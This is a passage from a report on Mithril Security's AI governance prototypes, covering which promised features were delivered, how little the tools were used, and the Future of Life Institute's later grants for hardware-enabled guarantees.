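| AIGovTool | Run on every GPU that Mithril's private-inference software supports | End of 2024 | None in the public code, which had not changed since 30 November 2023 when ecosyste.ms copied its details in April 2025 |
| AIGovTool | Let several parties own a model jointly | 2025 | None by April 2025 |
| AIGovTool | Add a switch that slows a model down | 2025 | None by April 2025 |
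| AICert | Keep the training data secret during fine-tuning | About July 2025 | None by May 2025; the public code had not changed since 25 June 2024 |
| BlindLlama | Run on clouds other than Azure | Nearly finished in summer 2024 | Unclear; the code changed until March 2025 |

Mithril did not publicly add GPU support to AIGovTool by its deadline. It is less clear whether the company missed the deadlines for the other features, because the copies of the repositories were made before those deadlines. Mithril may also have worked in private, since Millet invited interested readers to ask for access to early development. But it would have done so while putting its resources into LaVague and then, according to Sifted, after some of its staff had moved to H.

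Some of these features would have addressed serious objections to the prototypes. Joint ownership could have reduced the custodian's power over the borrower. If shutting down a model required the consent of three owners, a single company could not switch off a hospital's X-ray software in a dispute over fees. A slow-down switch would have given the custodian a milder option than a complete stop. The custodian could have cut the hospital from 1,000 queries a day to 100 while the two sides investigated suspected misuse, and the hospital could have kept using the software for its most urgent cases.

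GPU support would have been the most important step, because FLI's scenario of leasing powerful models to allies makes little sense on CPUs. It might also have made AIGovTool less secure. Millet promised compatibility with the GPUs in Mithril's existing stack, which relied largely on a vTPM, and a vTPM does not encrypt memory. A borrower running the model on its own premises would control the hypervisor and could copy the weights from memory. AIGovTool would have needed the newer GPUs with confidential computing to keep its first guarantee.

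Private fine-tuning mattered commercially to AICert because a bank or hospital that fine-tunes a model usually does so to use data that nobody else has. AICert's first release accepted only public data, and as far as the record to May 2025 shows, Mithril never published a version that could serve such customers. *PAL\*M* describes a system built since then that has the parts needed for private fine-tuning.

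In May 2025, the README in Mithril Security's AICert repository still listed Azure as the only supported cloud. Users therefore have to trust Microsoft, and a company that keeps its data with Amazon or Google would have to move it to Azure before it could obtain a certificate.

### Who used the prototypes

There is little public evidence of use outside Mithril and FLI, though private use is possible. In May 2025, AICert's repository had 15 stars, three open issues and two forks (copies in other users' accounts). Mithril Security's AIGovTool repository had no forks.

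The most prominent outside reference is in RAND's security guide, which lists AICert under commercial off-the-shelf solutions, beside products from Intel, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The listing is odd because the guide also notes that AICert was still under development as of August 2025 and advises against using it in production.

The note closely follows the warning in AICert's own README, and RAND cites Mithril's pages as its sources. The entry therefore shows that RAND's researchers knew of AICert and thought it relevant, but not that they tested it. The phrase "still under development" also doesn't show that anyone was working on AICert in August 2025. By May of that year, the public code had already gone almost 11 months without a change.

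Researchers have taken some notice of Mithril's work. The AIBoMGen paper assesses AICert's design, and Duddu cites PoisonGPT as an example of a false claim about a model. Both draw on Mithril's ideas, but neither reports running its software.

The testimonials on Mithril's website are mostly about its other products. The head of Avian, a digital forensics company, writes that BlindBox lets his firm use language models to help investigators analyse documents. The head of Scille, which makes software for sharing sensitive files, says that Mithril's technology "seemed one obvious choice" for a search tool. The unnamed head of a healthcare AI startup says only that Mithril "appears to offer a solution" to the privacy problems of AI tools for clinicians in places such as Britain's NHS. Only Aguirre's testimonial is about governance, and it describes what he hopes to achieve with Mithril.

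### FLI's later spending on hardware

FLI continued to fund hardware-backed governance after AICert. In the second half of 2024, it contributed $1 million to a grant round for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. These mechanisms would let several parties check that they are all keeping to an agreement about advanced AI without revealing their secrets to one another. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) reports a total of $4.1 million for the round. Jaan Tallinn gave $2.7 million and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million.

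Four advisers, called recommenders, estimated how much good each applicant would do with each extra dollar. For example, the first $100,000 might let a laboratory hire an engineer, while the fifth $100,000 might add little. Each funder then decided how much weight to give each adviser, and a program used these judgements to simulate ways of dividing the money. The funders could adjust the result before setting the final amounts.

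| Recipient | From FLI | From all three funders |
|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $0 | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil, security layers | $0 | $778,000 |
| Earendil, standards infrastructure | $0 | $564,000 |
| University of Southern California | $493,000 | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $0 | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $254,000 | $271,000 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $209,000 | $233,000 |
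| Mila, an AI institute in Quebec | $23,000 | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $21,000 | $22,000 |

Mithril is not on the list. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that the list shows most of the recommendations and that it might add others later. But the listed amounts from FLI already add up to exactly $1 million, so an unlisted FLI grant to Mithril in this round is unlikely. The list does not show whether Mithril applied.

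All of FLI's share went to universities and nonprofits, while Tallinn and Borgeson paid for the companies' projects. The fund does not explain this division.

The round was also large by Mithril's standards. FLI's $1 million equals about three quarters of the startup's pre-seed round, and the $4.1 million is more than three times the pre-seed amount. The money went to research on feasibility and technical maturity, which fits the hope FLI expressed in 2023 that working demonstrations would lead to better security features in future chips. None of the eight awards on FLI's page for 2025 is for hardware, although FLI made many other grants that year through separate calls for proposals.
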